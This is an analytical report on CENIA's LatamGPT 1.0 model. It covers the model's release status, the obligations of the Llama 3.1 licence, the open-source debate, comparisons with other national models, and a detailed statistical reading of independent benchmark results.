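The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 May, and Omar Florez announced them on 1 June. As vgaraujov pointed out, they came without benchmark scores, so anyone who wanted to know whether the regional training had worked had to test the model.

LatamGPT's Hugging Face listing shows an update to the model on 8 June, but not what changed. The update could have changed the weights, the settings or just the text of the model card. vgaraujov published test results two days later without identifying the version tested. If the update changed the weights or the conversation format, people who downloaded the model in its first week may get different results.

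By late July the listing showed 891 downloads for LatamGPT 1.0 and 1,980 for WayraPPL. The LatamGPT count is small for a model that a president had launched on television, even though a file of about 140 gigabytes is bound to attract fewer people than WayraPPL, a tool with 55 million parameters. The count also leaves out anyone who uses the model through a hosting company.

At least one other user has uploaded a copy of the model, under a name made up entirely of the letter *a*. The copy had 13 downloads in a month. Such copies would keep LatamGPT 1.0 available even if CENIA took down its own page.

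### What is public and what is missing

Florez's slides listed open code, data and benchmarks, and the corpus and documents were promised "soon" in the Hugging Face model card. Only the benchmarks seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

| Component | Public by December 2026? | Where | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | Yes | Hugging Face, as Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0 | Llama 3.1 Community License |
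| Weights before fine-tuning (CPT only) | No public copy known | None | None announced |
| LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 | No public copy known | Promised on Hugging Face | None announced |
| Data catalogue | No public copy known | Promised in the model card | None announced |
| Technical report | No public copy known | Promised in the model card | None announced |
| Training code | No public copy known | None | None announced |
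| CHOCLO | Yes | Hugging Face | Unclear |
| Trueque | Yes, a beta version with 500 questions | Hugging Face | Unclear |
| WayraPPL | Yes | Hugging Face | Apache 2.0 |

The evidence is strongest for the weights, because the late-July listing includes every model the project had published by then. Coverage of the two question sets describes them as openly available but does not mention a licence, so anyone who wants to reuse the questions in a product would need to check the terms.

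The corpus may be late for legal reasons. A library that agreed to let CENIA train a model on its books has not necessarily agreed to let the public download them, and court rulings need more careful anonymisation if anybody can search them. Neither problem applies to a catalogue, which would only need to list the sources, their size and the terms on which CENIA obtained them. The technical report should be easier still to publish, since the team must already know training settings such as the learning rate.

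Without the corpus or the catalogue, outsiders can't check whether the training text included the pages that the CHOCLO questions are based on. If it did, that would affect how to interpret the scores.

### The Llama 3.1 licence

LatamGPT 1.0 comes under Meta's licence because it is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. CENIA's training changed that model's weights, and there is no separate file containing only CENIA's changes. Under the Llama 3.1 Community License, dated 23 July 2024, CENIA owns its modifications but can distribute the combined model only on Meta's terms.

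The licence generally allows anyone to use, copy, modify and distribute the model worldwide without paying, including for commercial use, which CENIA lists among the intended uses. Anyone who distributes the model or offers a product that contains it must prominently display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. Anyone who shares the weights must also include a copy of the licence and a short file with Meta's copyright notice.

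The licence also requires developers who use Llama to make or improve another model, and then distribute that model, to give it a name beginning with "Llama". This is why the model's file name starts that way, though the project can still be called Latam-GPT.

The same condition covers models trained on Llama's "outputs or results", so it may also apply to WayraPPL, whose teacher was a Llama 3 model with a billion parameters. Meta introduced that size with Llama 3.2, whose licence has the same naming rule. If a perplexity score counts as a result, the tool's name should arguably start with "Llama" too. LatamGPT published it as Wayra-Perplexity-Estimator-55M under Apache 2.0, an open source licence with no such rule. Meta is unlikely to pursue anyone over a small text filter, but a company planning to build on it might want legal advice.

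Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 3.1 came out need a separate licence, which Meta can refuse for any reason. This requirement affects a few very large companies, such as Google and ByteDance, but not companies that pass the limit later.

Meta's acceptable-use policy, which is part of the licence, prohibits everyone from using the model for crimes such as fraud and trafficking, and also for common state activities, including military work, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure. In November 2024 Meta announced that US national security agencies could use Llama, and it later extended this to several US allies. A Latin American army or electricity grid operator would need Meta's permission to use Latam-GPT for these purposes, which is at odds with the talk of sovereignty at the launch.

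Meta can end the licence if a user breaks the conditions, and the user must then delete the model, even from their own servers. A change in Meta's business plans does not entitle it to withdraw the licence from a user who keeps to the terms.

### Two cases: a school tutor and a legal assistant

Suppose a ministry of education wants a history tutor for secondary schools. It downloads LatamGPT 1.0, runs it on its own servers and builds a chat page for pupils. It doesn't need to pay Meta or CENIA or get their approval. It must put "Built with Llama" on the page or in the documentation, but it can give the tutor any name. If the ministry also fine-tunes the model on the national curriculum, it would be safest to name the new model something like Llama-Historia. That name doesn't have to appear outside the documentation, because the naming rule applies only to the model.

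Under the acceptable-use policy, the ministry must tell users about known dangers of the system, so it should tell pupils that the tutor makes factual errors. It must not pass off the tutor's answers as a human teacher's. If the ministry wanted the program to guess which pupils had dyslexia, it would need whatever legal rights and consents apply to health information. CENIA goes further than the licence in its model card. It lists education as a high-impact field in which nobody should use the model without additional controls, and it makes whoever builds the product responsible for filters and testing.

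The clauses on governing law, jurisdiction and indemnity are the most likely to hold up the ministry. California law governs the licence, and California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. The user must also cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over that user's use of the model. A public body may have no authority to take on an open-ended liability to a foreign company. The ministry could avoid some of this by buying the tutor from a contractor that accepts the licence itself, though it would then depend on the contractor.

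If a Colombian start-up fine-tuned LatamGPT 1.0 on labour law and sold the result to law firms to install on their own machines, it could charge any price. It could also keep its training examples secret, because the licence doesn't require anyone to publish improvements. Because it would be distributing weights, it would have to include the licence and the copyright file. It could call the model Llama-Laboral-70B but not Laboral-GPT.

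Its customers would also have to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, which forbids the unauthorised practice of law. The policy should allow an assistant that drafts documents for qualified lawyers, but a chatbot that tells dismissed workers whether to sue might breach it, depending on Colombian rules about who may give legal advice.

The start-up would also lose its licence if it sued anyone on the grounds that Llama infringed its copyright. A small software company is unlikely to bring such a suit, but a publisher might. A newspaper that used Latam-GPT in its newsroom and then sued Meta for training Llama on its articles would have to stop using the model. Press coverage of Latam-GPT has hardly mentioned this drawback for the region's publishers.

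### Is it open source?

The strict meaning of open source comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software and published one for AI in October 2024. The AI definition sets requirements for the licence, the training code and information about the data, so that anyone can use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission.

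LatamGPT 1.0 meets none of the three requirements. Meta's licence restricts who may use the weights and what they may use them for. Free software for running Llama models is easy to find, but CENIA has not published its training code. CENIA has briefly described its training corpus, and Meta has given only the rough proportions of its own.

CENIA could fix part of this by publishing its code, the catalogue and the technical report. It would not have to release the corpus, because the definition allows developers to describe data they cannot share. Some free-software advocates consider this too lenient. However much CENIA publishes, the model will still not meet the definition, because CENIA cannot describe the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used or change Meta's licence.

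OSI has objected to Llama licences since Llama 2 came out in 2023. It mainly complained that Meta discriminated between users, through the 700 million limit, and between purposes, through the acceptable-use policy. Both complaints apply to Llama 3.1. OSI later criticised terms that shut European users out of some Llama models that handle images, but those terms began with Llama 3.2 and do not affect LatamGPT 1.0.

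Meta calls Llama open source anyway. In his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published the day Llama 3.1 came out, Mark Zuckerberg argued that organisations need models they can adapt, run privately and keep without depending on one supplier. When OSI published its definition, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that there was no single definition of open source AI and older definitions did not cover the complexity of modern models.

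Meta has a point about the training data. Software has source code that a programmer can read and edit, but the closest equivalent for a language model might be its weights, its training text or both, and people who care about openness disagree on this. The 700 million limit, however, has nothing to do with the complexity of AI. A word processor with the same clause would not count as open source under OSI's much older definition for software. Zuckerberg's practical arguments are stronger, and most of them apply equally well if the models are called "open weights".

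CENIA has a stronger defence than Meta because choosing Llama left it no choice about the licence. It has also been fairly careful with the term "open source". The developers describe their goal in the model card as an "open, multilingual, and culturally relevant model", and the project's Hugging Face profile calls Latam-GPT an "open Latin American initiative". The stronger wording comes mainly from others. Brookings wrote in November 2025 that the model "will be open-source", and Linna was still calling it an open source model in October 2026, four months after the licence became public.

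The main exception is Florez's slides, which promised open code and data. It seems fairer to hold CENIA to that promise than to the headlines, because CENIA had the power to release its code and data but not to change Meta's licence. Soto made a more modest promise at the launch, that companies and public institutions could use the model free of charge, and the June release fulfilled it.

### Models that publish more

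Spain's ALIA-40b was published more fully. According to Hugging Face's *ALIA-40b Model Card*, its developers trained it from scratch on 9.37 trillion tokens and released it under Apache 2.0, along with all the training scripts and configuration files. The ministry and the start-up in the cases above could use it without naming rules, banned purposes or a notice in the interface, but would have to keep the licence and copyright notices when passing on the weights.

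Even so, an outsider could not rebuild ALIA-40b exactly. The developers compiled some of the text themselves, including collections of Spanish court orders and scientific articles, and the summary of the data licences is available only on request by e-mail. These gaps are much smaller than LatamGPT's. A researcher can see that one web collection, Colossal OSCAR, supplied 53% of ALIA-40b's tokens, while no comparable figure exists for LatamGPT Corpus 1.0.

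Switzerland's Apertus is closer to Latam-GPT in size. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The weights are under Apache 2.0, and the developers also published their training code, copies of the model saved during training and scripts for reconstructing the training data. The scripts are a useful precedent for CENIA because they let others recover much of the text from its original sources without the developers distributing it.

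Training a model this open from scratch takes a lot of compute. By the six-operations rule, ALIA-40b took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations and the larger Apertus about 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 18 and 50 times as many as CENIA's continued pretraining. Spain and Switzerland had large public supercomputers for the work, whereas CENIA had cloud credits.

The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a "fully open source" model for European Portuguese. Like CENIA, its developers started from an existing model, but they chose EuroLLM-9B, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, and reworked the last phase of its pretraining. They could also reuse 40 billion tokens of the original EuroLLM mix, a kind of replay that CENIA could only imitate. They list the size and licence of each fine-tuning dataset. EuroLLM-9B is much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, so choosing it meant less general ability, but AMALIA shows that a model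 adapted from an existing one can still be released openly.

When CENIA switched to Llama in the first half of 2025, it had no obvious alternative with a more permissive licence. Apertus, the most natural candidate for a multilingual model of that size, came out several months later. CENIA has more models to choose from for the next version. TeleSemana noted that CENIA's October 2026 agreement with Microsoft does not specify the terms on which others may modify or reuse Latam-GPT. Meta's licence will set most of those terms if Pablo Barceló's team builds on Llama again, but CENIA can write its own if the team starts from Apertus or another model under Apache 2.0.

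## June 2026: the first independent tests

On 9 June 2026, Vladimir Araujo, the researcher behind the site vgaraujov, published the first evidence of how well LatamGPT 1.0, CENIA's first adaptation of Llama, worked. He ran it and three other models on four general tests in Spanish and on CHOCLO, one of CENIA's two question sets about Latin America. A day later he added results for the other set, Trueque, in a revised version. LatamGPT came first on CHOCLO, second on Trueque and last on three of the four general tests.

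The revised post also corrects the first post's claim that the Llama model in the comparison was the base model CENIA had started from. It was Meta's instruct version, which has had a great deal of training that the base model never had. The correction changes what the scores mean, though the scores themselves are the same in both posts. The scores below come from the revised post.

Araujo worked independently of CENIA, but he wrote a 2021 paper with Álvaro Soto, who later became the public face of Latam-GPT. He calls himself a "friendly critic" who knows some of the people involved.

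### How CENIA built CHOCLO and Trueque

*Choclo* is the Andean word for a corncob, which Mexicans call *elote*. The question set of that name comes from Wikidata, which stores facts as statements with three parts: an item, a property and a value. One statement might link the item "Gabriela Mistral" through the property "place of birth" to the value "Vicuña". Many such statements together form a network called a knowledge graph. According to Florez, the team built a graph around popular Wikidata entities with a connection to Latin America and derived questions and answers from it. The statement about Mistral could become "Where was Gabriela Mistral born?", with "Vicuña" as the reference answer. (This is an invented example.)

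Florez's slides give a total of 200,000 questions and answers, but the release Araujo tested has 104,847. The team may have discarded the rest as faulty or repetitive. The questions cover food, plants and animals, geography, traditions and public figures, at three difficulty levels.

This method produces a huge number of questions with little effort, and a program can look up each answer. But the questions reflect what Wikidata's volunteers chose to record, which may differ greatly from what people in the region want to ask.

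Trueque is built from questions and answers that CENIA collected from Latin American users over six months through its live chat site, Copuchat. The team cleaned and filtered the material down to 2,000 pairs. The first public version is a beta with 500 human-reviewed questions. These are probably closer to real use than CHOCLO's, although Chileans may be overrepresented because the site was run from Chile.

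### How to score a free answer

Models answer both sets in their own words, so scoring requires judging whether each answer matches the reference. CHOCLO includes a scoring system that combines three methods. A question from LatamQA, a separate test by Karmim and colleagues, shows why one method may not be enough. The question is which Mexican state has the *memela*, a thick maize tortilla with toppings, as a traditional dish. The reference answer is "The *memela* is a traditional dish from the state of Puebla."

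- **Word overlap** counts the words that two answers share. The correct answer "Puebla" shares only one of the reference's eleven words. The same sentence with "Jalisco" at the end shares ten and is wrong.
- **Embedding similarity** turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how closely the two lists agree. This copes better with paraphrases. But Puebla and Jalisco are both Mexican states, so the wrong sentence would still score well.
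- **An AI judge** is another language model that compares the answer with the reference and rules on whether they mean the same. It should get both cases right, though it makes mistakes of its own.

Araujo used only the AI judge for both CHOCLO and Trueque. His judge was gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each tested model's score is the percentage of its answers that the judge accepted. CENIA had not fully documented its own judging, so he advises readers to use the scores to compare the four models, not as official results.

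No scoring method can correct for an incomplete reference answer. For example, *memelas* are also an everyday food in Oaxaca, but a model that gave them as its answer would get no credit because the reference answer omits them.

### The regional results

Araujo chose instruct models no larger than LatamGPT. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct comes from the same base model as LatamGPT. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B are less than half the size of Llama 3.1 70B but about two years newer.

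| Answers accepted by the judge (%) | LatamGPT 1.0 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CHOCLO, all 104,847 questions** | **39.5** | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| CHOCLO, easy | 59.8 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 45.1 |
| CHOCLO, intermediate | 33.9 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| CHOCLO, hard | 24.9 | 23.6 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| **Trueque, 500 questions** | 54.2 | 51.6 | **67.0** | 46.0 |

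LatamGPT leads at every level of CHOCLO, but it got six in ten questions wrong, including three-quarters of the hard ones. Someone building a history tutor on it would need to give it reliable reference texts.

For all four models, the overall CHOCLO score is the plain average of the scores at the three levels, so the levels are probably the same size. The total number of questions is exactly three times 34,949, so CENIA may have generated one question at each level for each of 34,949 entities.

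LatamGPT's lead over Llama is largest on the easy questions, at 2.7 points, and smallest on the hard ones, at 1.3. Its net gain equals 6.3% of the easy questions that Llama got wrong, but only 1.7% of the hard questions that Llama got wrong. This slightly weakens CENIA's case, since the regional corpus was supposed to help most with facts that are rare on the web. The pattern would matter less if "hard" referred to how CENIA phrased a question rather than how obscure the fact is.

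### How much of this could be chance

A test is a sample of all the questions that its makers could have used, and a different sample would have produced slightly different scores. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the standard error of the difference between two models is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference should contain the true one about 95% of the time.

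For LatamGPT on CHOCLO, *p* is 0.395 and *n* is 104,847, which gives a standard error of 0.15 points. Llama's standard error is almost the same, so the standard error of the difference is 0.21 points. The lead of 1.9 points is about nine times that.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: LatamGPT over Llama | 1.9 | 0.21 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Trueque: LatamGPT over Llama | 2.6 | 3.2 | −3.6 to 8.8 |
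| Trueque: LatamGPT over Qwen | 8.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 to 14.4 |
| Trueque: Gemma over LatamGPT | 12.8 | 3.1 | 6.8 to 18.8 |

On Trueque, LatamGPT answered 271 questions correctly and Llama answered 258. This lead is larger than LatamGPT's lead over Llama on CHOCLO, but a difference of 13 questions could easily be chance. Gemma answered 335 correctly, and luck in the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

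The formula assumes that each model answered a separate random set of questions. LatamGPT and Llama answered the same set, so only the questions that exactly one of them got right can separate them. The test for this case divides the lead by the square root of the number of those questions. A lead of 13 questions would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 only if exactly one model was right on fewer than 44 of the 500. That is possible for two models with the same base but seems unlikely after 297 billion tokens of further training and separate fine-tuning. With the simpler formula, confirming a lead of 2.6 points would take about 2,800 questions, more than CENIA collected.

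CHOCLO has a different weakness, which is that its questions are not all independent. A model whose training data didn't mention a particular poet will probably fail every question about her. If the questions come in groups of three that a model gets either all right or all wrong, the standard error rises to 0.37 points, and the lead is still five times the standard error. The lead would be barely distinguishable from chance only if the whole set held no more information than about 5,000 independent questions.

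### What put Gemma and Qwen behind

Araujo attributes the CHOCLO result to the regional corpus. He thinks Gemma and Qwen did worse because their training data lacked facts about things like a Chilean dish or a Peruvian tradition, and he argues that a model cannot work out such facts by reasoning.

His table only partly supports this. Meta's Llama wasn't trained on CENIA's corpus either, but it scored 37.6, or 95% of LatamGPT's score. Llama beat Gemma by 6.3 points, while LatamGPT beat Llama by less than a third of that. Most of the gap between LatamGPT and Gemma must therefore have another cause.

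Size is one possible explanation. The two leading models on CHOCLO both have 70 billion parameters, and a larger model can store more isolated facts, such as birthplaces. Karmim and colleagues found that France's Mistral models improved steadily with size on LatamQA, by 5 to 8 points for most of the biggest countries. But size doesn't reliably predict scores across companies. On the questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.2%, slightly above Qwen2.5-14B's 68.8%, and Kimi-K2-thinking, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, scored only 71.6%. Training text also matters, and Araujo may be right about Qwen in particular.

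LatamGPT scored 1.9 points higher than Meta's instruct model on CHOCLO, or about 2,000 more right answers. This difference does not isolate what the corpus added, because Araujo did not test the Llama base model on CHOCLO, and Meta's fine-tuning could have raised or lowered the instruct model's recall of Latin American facts.

Gemma may have won on Trueque because people asked about better-known things than the entities in Wikidata's long lists, or asked questions that call for an explanation as well as a fact. A strong general model has the advantage in both cases. For choosing a model to answer the public's questions, Trueque deserves more weight than its 500 questions might suggest, because they came from the public. On that evidence Gemma is the better choice in Spanish, and its weights take up less than half as much memory as Latam-GPT's.

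Both tests measure what a model can recall without looking anything up. If a program gave the model the relevant Wikidata entry along with each question, even a small model could probably answer most of CHOCLO. Araujo proposes this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, as one way to make regional data useful to any model. He suspects that the data will outlast LatamGPT's weights.

That is a reasonable expectation, since new open models arrive every few weeks without making a parliamentary transcript obsolete. But it is too early to call the data behind Latam-GPT "a real public good", as he does, because the corpus is not public, although the question sets are.

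### The general tests

Araujo could find no widely accepted set of general tests for models in Spanish, so he put together his own from four existing ones:

- **MMLU-ProX** is a harder, multilingual descendant of the MMLU exam, with up to ten options per question.
- **MGSM** is the set of maths problems that Meta and Nvidia also used. Here the model writes out its working in Spanish.
- **EQ-Bench** uses short dialogues. The model rates how strongly a character feels each of several emotions.
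- **HeadQA** comes from Spanish exams for specialist jobs in healthcare.

| Test, in Spanish | Questions | LatamGPT 1.0 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 (faulty) | 52.0 |

On MMLU-ProX, LatamGPT trails Llama by 15.7 points, with a 95% range of 14.4 to 16.9. Allowing for guesses makes the loss look larger. Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025), in *La Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models for Spanish and other languages of Spain, adjust multiple-choice scores with the formula

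adjusted score = (score − guessing score) / (maximum − guessing score)

With a guessing score of about 10%, LatamGPT gets 40% and Llama 57%. LatamGPT therefore has only about 70% of Llama's advantage over guessing.

The 10-point gap on MGSM is a difference of 25 problems, with 197 right answers against 222. Its 95% range is wide, from 3.6 to 16.4 points, but does not include zero. On HeadQA, LatamGPT leads by 0.8 points, but the range of −1.9 to 3.4 includes zero, so the result shows no clear difference between the models.

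EQ-Bench gives each item a score instead of marking it right or wrong, so the uncertainty depends on how much those scores vary, which Araujo does not report. By the same method as before, the 6.4-point gap would be outside sampling error unless the standard deviation of the item scores was more than about 30 points.

The newer models are much further ahead on MMLU-ProX. Gemma beats LatamGPT by 37 points, even though Araujo switched off "thinking", the long written reasoning that Gemma and Qwen can produce before they answer. Switching it off makes the comparison fairer to the two older models, which lack it. Users can switch it back on, so the gap on maths and exam questions is probably wider in practice.

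Gemma's HeadQA score of about 21% is not a reliable measure of its medical knowledge. Araujo notes that the score is below what blind guessing would get, and Gemma, which had the best result on MMLU-ProX, is unlikely to be that weak in medicine. He ran the test three times and got about 21% each time. This suggests that the score isn't a random fluctuation, but a fault in the set-up would have affected all three runs.

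Such a fault is plausible because of how the software marks multiple-choice questions. Grandury and colleagues explain that their ranking compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. Araujo uses the same testing software, and HeadQA seems to work this way in his tests. A small mismatch between the software and the input format Gemma expects could distort those probabilities. For MMLU-ProX and MGSM, the software extracts the final answer from the model's text and checks for an exact match, so a correct answer in an unexpected format can count as wrong.

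None of the four tests came from Latin America. HeadQA is from Spain, and the others are translations from English. Grandury and colleagues warn that translated tests often fail to represent the culture of the language's speakers. The scores still matter to Latin American users who want help with algebra, because algebra is much the same there as in English-speaking countries.

### CENIA as both developer and examiner

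CENIA made both the model and the two regional tests, so it could have favoured subjects that its corpus covers well, even unintentionally. Gemma's clear win on Trueque is some evidence that the tests do not just measure knowledge of the material CENIA used to train its model.

Overlap between the training text and the questions is harder to rule out. Much of what is in Wikidata also appears on Wikipedia and elsewhere on the web, so the corpus almost certainly contains some of the facts behind CHOCLO. That is fine, because the training was meant to teach the model facts about Latin America. It would be more of a problem if CENIA had generated practice questions from the same Wikidata statements, since LatamGPT would then have been trained on CHOCLO's style of question. Florez's plan included question-and-answer text in the last 60 billion tokens, from sources that CENIA has not named. Conversations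 from Copuchat could also have gone into the fine-tuning examples.

The scores would be meaningless if the training text had contained many of CHOCLO's questions with their answers. This is unlikely, because a model that had memorised much of the set should have beaten Llama by far more than 1.9 points.

Outsiders could investigate further without the corpus by rewording several hundred CHOCLO questions to see whether LatamGPT's lead shrinks, or by writing new questions from Wikidata statements added after the model's training.

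### One judge and one language

Araujo used the same judge for every model, which makes the comparison fairer but does not guarantee that it is fair. Suppose a model's true share of right answers is *p*, and the judge wrongly rejects a share *m* of the right answers and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

measured score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If *m* and *f* are the same for both models, the measured lead is the true lead multiplied by 1 − m − f, so the judge's errors make the lead look smaller but cannot create one.

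The judge's mistakes could favor one model if they depend on the model's style. A long answer that mentions four towns may be marked correct because one of them is right. If both models answered 38% of questions correctly (*p* = 0.38), but the judge wrongly accepted 5% of Llama's wrong answers and 8% of LatamGPT's, LatamGPT would appear to lead by 1.9 points, which is its entire advantage on CHOCLO. A larger question set would not remove this bias.

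There is no evidence that the judge favoured LatamGPT. But Araujo does not report checking its grades against human ones, and a slight bias could produce a lead this small. People could test for bias by grading several hundred answers from each model without seeing which model wrote them. Gemma's 12.8-point lead on Trueque is more reliable, because only a much stronger bias could produce it.

All of the tests, including the instructions to the judge, were in Spanish, although Latam-GPT is also meant for Portuguese. There are no published Portuguese scores, and the Spanish results are a poor guide to how well the model handles Portuguese. The new training text could have helped its Portuguese more than its Spanish, or the fine-tuning examples could have been mostly in Spanish and left its Portuguese weaker.

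### CENIA's own scores and the missing results

CENIA has run its own comparison of Latam-GPT with other models on the project's benchmark. Florez's slides include a chart of it, credited to Alexandra García and the LatamGPT team. The models range from 20 billion to a trillion parameters and include GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. The chart includes a score of 0.51, but it is not clear which model it belongs to, so it cannot be used to confirm or contradict Araujo's results.

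A note on the chart gives Gemma 3 as an example of a family represented by its largest model, which is consistent with one of the listed sizes, 27 billion parameters. Araujo tested the next generation, Gemma 4. A model can compare well with Gemma 3 and still score below Gemma 4, so the choice of comparison models may affect the results as much as the choice of questions.

In late June the project's Hugging Face page, Latam-GPT, also listed Eval Runner, a tool for testing models and producing performance reports, but the page showed no scores. As of early December 2026, six months after the release, Araujo's comparison was still the only published one known to include LatamGPT.

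LatamQA would have been a useful second test, but no Latam-GPT scores on it are known to have been published since the March paper. The test covers 20 Latin American countries with 23,499 multiple-choice questions in Spanish or Portuguese, and includes a separate set about Spain.

Karmim and colleagues started from Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile" and followed their subcategories, while a sociologist removed irrelevant branches. That left 154,000 articles. The researchers labelled 500 of them by hand for cultural relevance to train a classifier, which filtered the rest. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then wrote a question, the right answer and several wrong ones from each selected article. The researchers checked 100 answers against their articles and found no invented facts.

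The questions cover livelier subjects than a typical Wikidata entry. One is about *glíglico*, the language Julio Cortázar invented for his novel *Rayuela*, and another is about the day of the month when Argentines, Uruguayans, Brazilians and Paraguayans traditionally eat gnocchi (the 29th).

The published results set a demanding standard for a regional model:

| LatamQA score (%) | Brazil, in Portuguese | Spanish-speaking Latin America | Spain |
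|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-large | 84.3 | 85.4 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0 | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| PatagonIA | 81.5 | 82.0 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

PatagonIA, the Chilean specialist, did no better than Mistral's medium-sized general model, which scored 83.9% on Spanish-speaking Latin America. Every model did better on Spain than on Latin America. That gap is probably the best available measure of the neglect that Latam-GPT is meant to correct, because the two sets share a language and differ only in culture. Testing Latam-GPT on both sets would show whether its regional corpus had narrowed the gap. The wrong answer options in this test make its scores much higher than CHOCLO's, so the two tests' percentages are not comparable.

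La Leaderboard would be another natural place to test Latam-GPT. María Grandury and colleagues had ranked 50 models on it by February 2025, and anyone can submit another. Its Spanish tests include material in the varieties of Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, and research groups have donated tests in Quechua, Guaraní, Aymara and Náhuatl. Grandury, the paper's first author, is also listed as a member on Latam-GPT's Hugging Face page, LatamGPT.

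LatamGPT's knowledge of everyday vocabulary is also untested, although regional words were central to Florez's case for the corpus. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) covers this subject but does not include LatamGPT. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.77 on words from Spain, 0.71 on words from Mexico and 0.48 on words from Cuba. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on Cuban words, at 0.52, with about a quarter as many parameters. A larger Llama trained on CENIA's additional text might do well on this test, especially for the smaller countries where Gemma is weak.

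## Why the model scores below Meta's version on general tests

LatamGPT and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct started from the same base model, so their 15.7-point gap on MMLU-ProX comes from what CENIA and Meta did next, or from the way the test read their answers. Let *C* be the change in score from CENIA's continued pretraining, *S* the change from its supervised fine-tuning, and *M* the change from Meta's post-training, which is everything Meta did to turn the base model into the instruct version. Then

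C + S − M = −15.7

The base model's score cancels out. Forgetting would make *C* negative, and poor fine-tuning would leave *S* near zero or negative. But if *M* is large enough, there could be a gap even if CENIA's training did no harm.

### The case for forgetting

Vladimir Araujo writes on his site vgaraujov that catastrophic forgetting is the most likely cause. He argues that instruction tuning usually raises exam scores a little, as when Meta's post-training took Llama 3.1 70B from 79.3 to 83.6 on MMLU, so CENIA's fine-tuning should also have helped. Since LatamGPT still scored far below Meta's version, the loss probably happened earlier, during continued pretraining. This is plausible because at least one of CENIA's own tests showed a ten-point drop on MMLU.

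Araujo's figures give *M* a value of 4.3 in the equation, so CENIA's two stages together lowered the score by 11.4 points if Meta's post-training helped as much on MMLU-ProX as on MMLU. But MMLU-ProX is a translation of MMLU-Pro, an English exam with more questions that need working out, and post-training helps much more on that kind of test. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists MMLU-Pro scores of 53.8 for the 70B base model and 66.4 for the instruct version. If that 12.6-point gain carries over to Spanish, CENIA's two stages lowered the score by only 3.1 points.

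Araujo also assumes that CENIA's fine-tuning raised the score because Meta's did. The size of the forgetting depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Gain from Meta's post-training (*M*) | Gain from CENIA's fine-tuning (*S*) | Implied loss in continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.3 | 15.7 |
| 4.3 | 0 | 11.4 |
| 12.6 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| 12.6 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 12.6 | −3.1 | 0 |

The rows with 12.6 are more believable, since that figure comes from the English original of the same exam. Anyone with enough hardware could replace the English figure with a Spanish one by running Meta's base model on MMLU-ProX. Separating *C* from *S* is harder because, as Araujo points out, doing so would require the weights from before fine-tuning, which CENIA has not released.

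### Weaker instruction training

Much of such a gap can come from the instruction stage, as results from the Japanese project Swallow LLM show. The team, from the Institute of Science Tokyo and the research institute AIST, adapts open models to Japanese and publishes scores before and after each stage. Its project page, *Llama 3.1 Swallow*, reports that continued pretraining lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's average on English tests by only 0.6 points. The team then fine-tuned the resulting model on its own examples. The model card, also titled *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024), lists an English average of 57.2 for the fine-tuned model and 63.2 for Meta's instruct version.

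The gap had grown tenfold, to 6 points, and about 5.4 of those points came from the difference in instruction training. It was widest in programming, at 25 points, and in school maths, at 14. The Japanese team's model scored slightly higher on two tests of common sense and basic science. Meta had trained its instruct models with several rounds of fine-tuning and preference training, which a single round of fine-tuning did not match.

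LatamGPT also had one fine-tuning stage, so the same thing probably happened to it. If so, part of the 16-point gap is a benefit LatamGPT never received rather than an ability it lost.

### When a right answer counts as wrong

Some of the gap may also come from MMLU-ProX's exact-match scoring. If the software looks for "La respuesta es (C)" and the model writes "Lo correcto sería la tercera opción" ("The third option would be correct"), the software may find no letter and mark the question wrong. The same can happen if the model hits a length limit before giving its answer. A model with less instruction training is more likely to make such mistakes, because instruction training teaches models to follow a required format.

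If *k* is the share of questions a model can answer and *r* the share of its right answers that the software can read, then, ignoring lucky guesses,

measured score = k × r

If the software read all of Llama's answers and LatamGPT was just as able, the software must have missed about a quarter of LatamGPT's right answers (*r* = 45.8/61.5 = 0.74). On the MGSM maths problems, it must have missed 11%.

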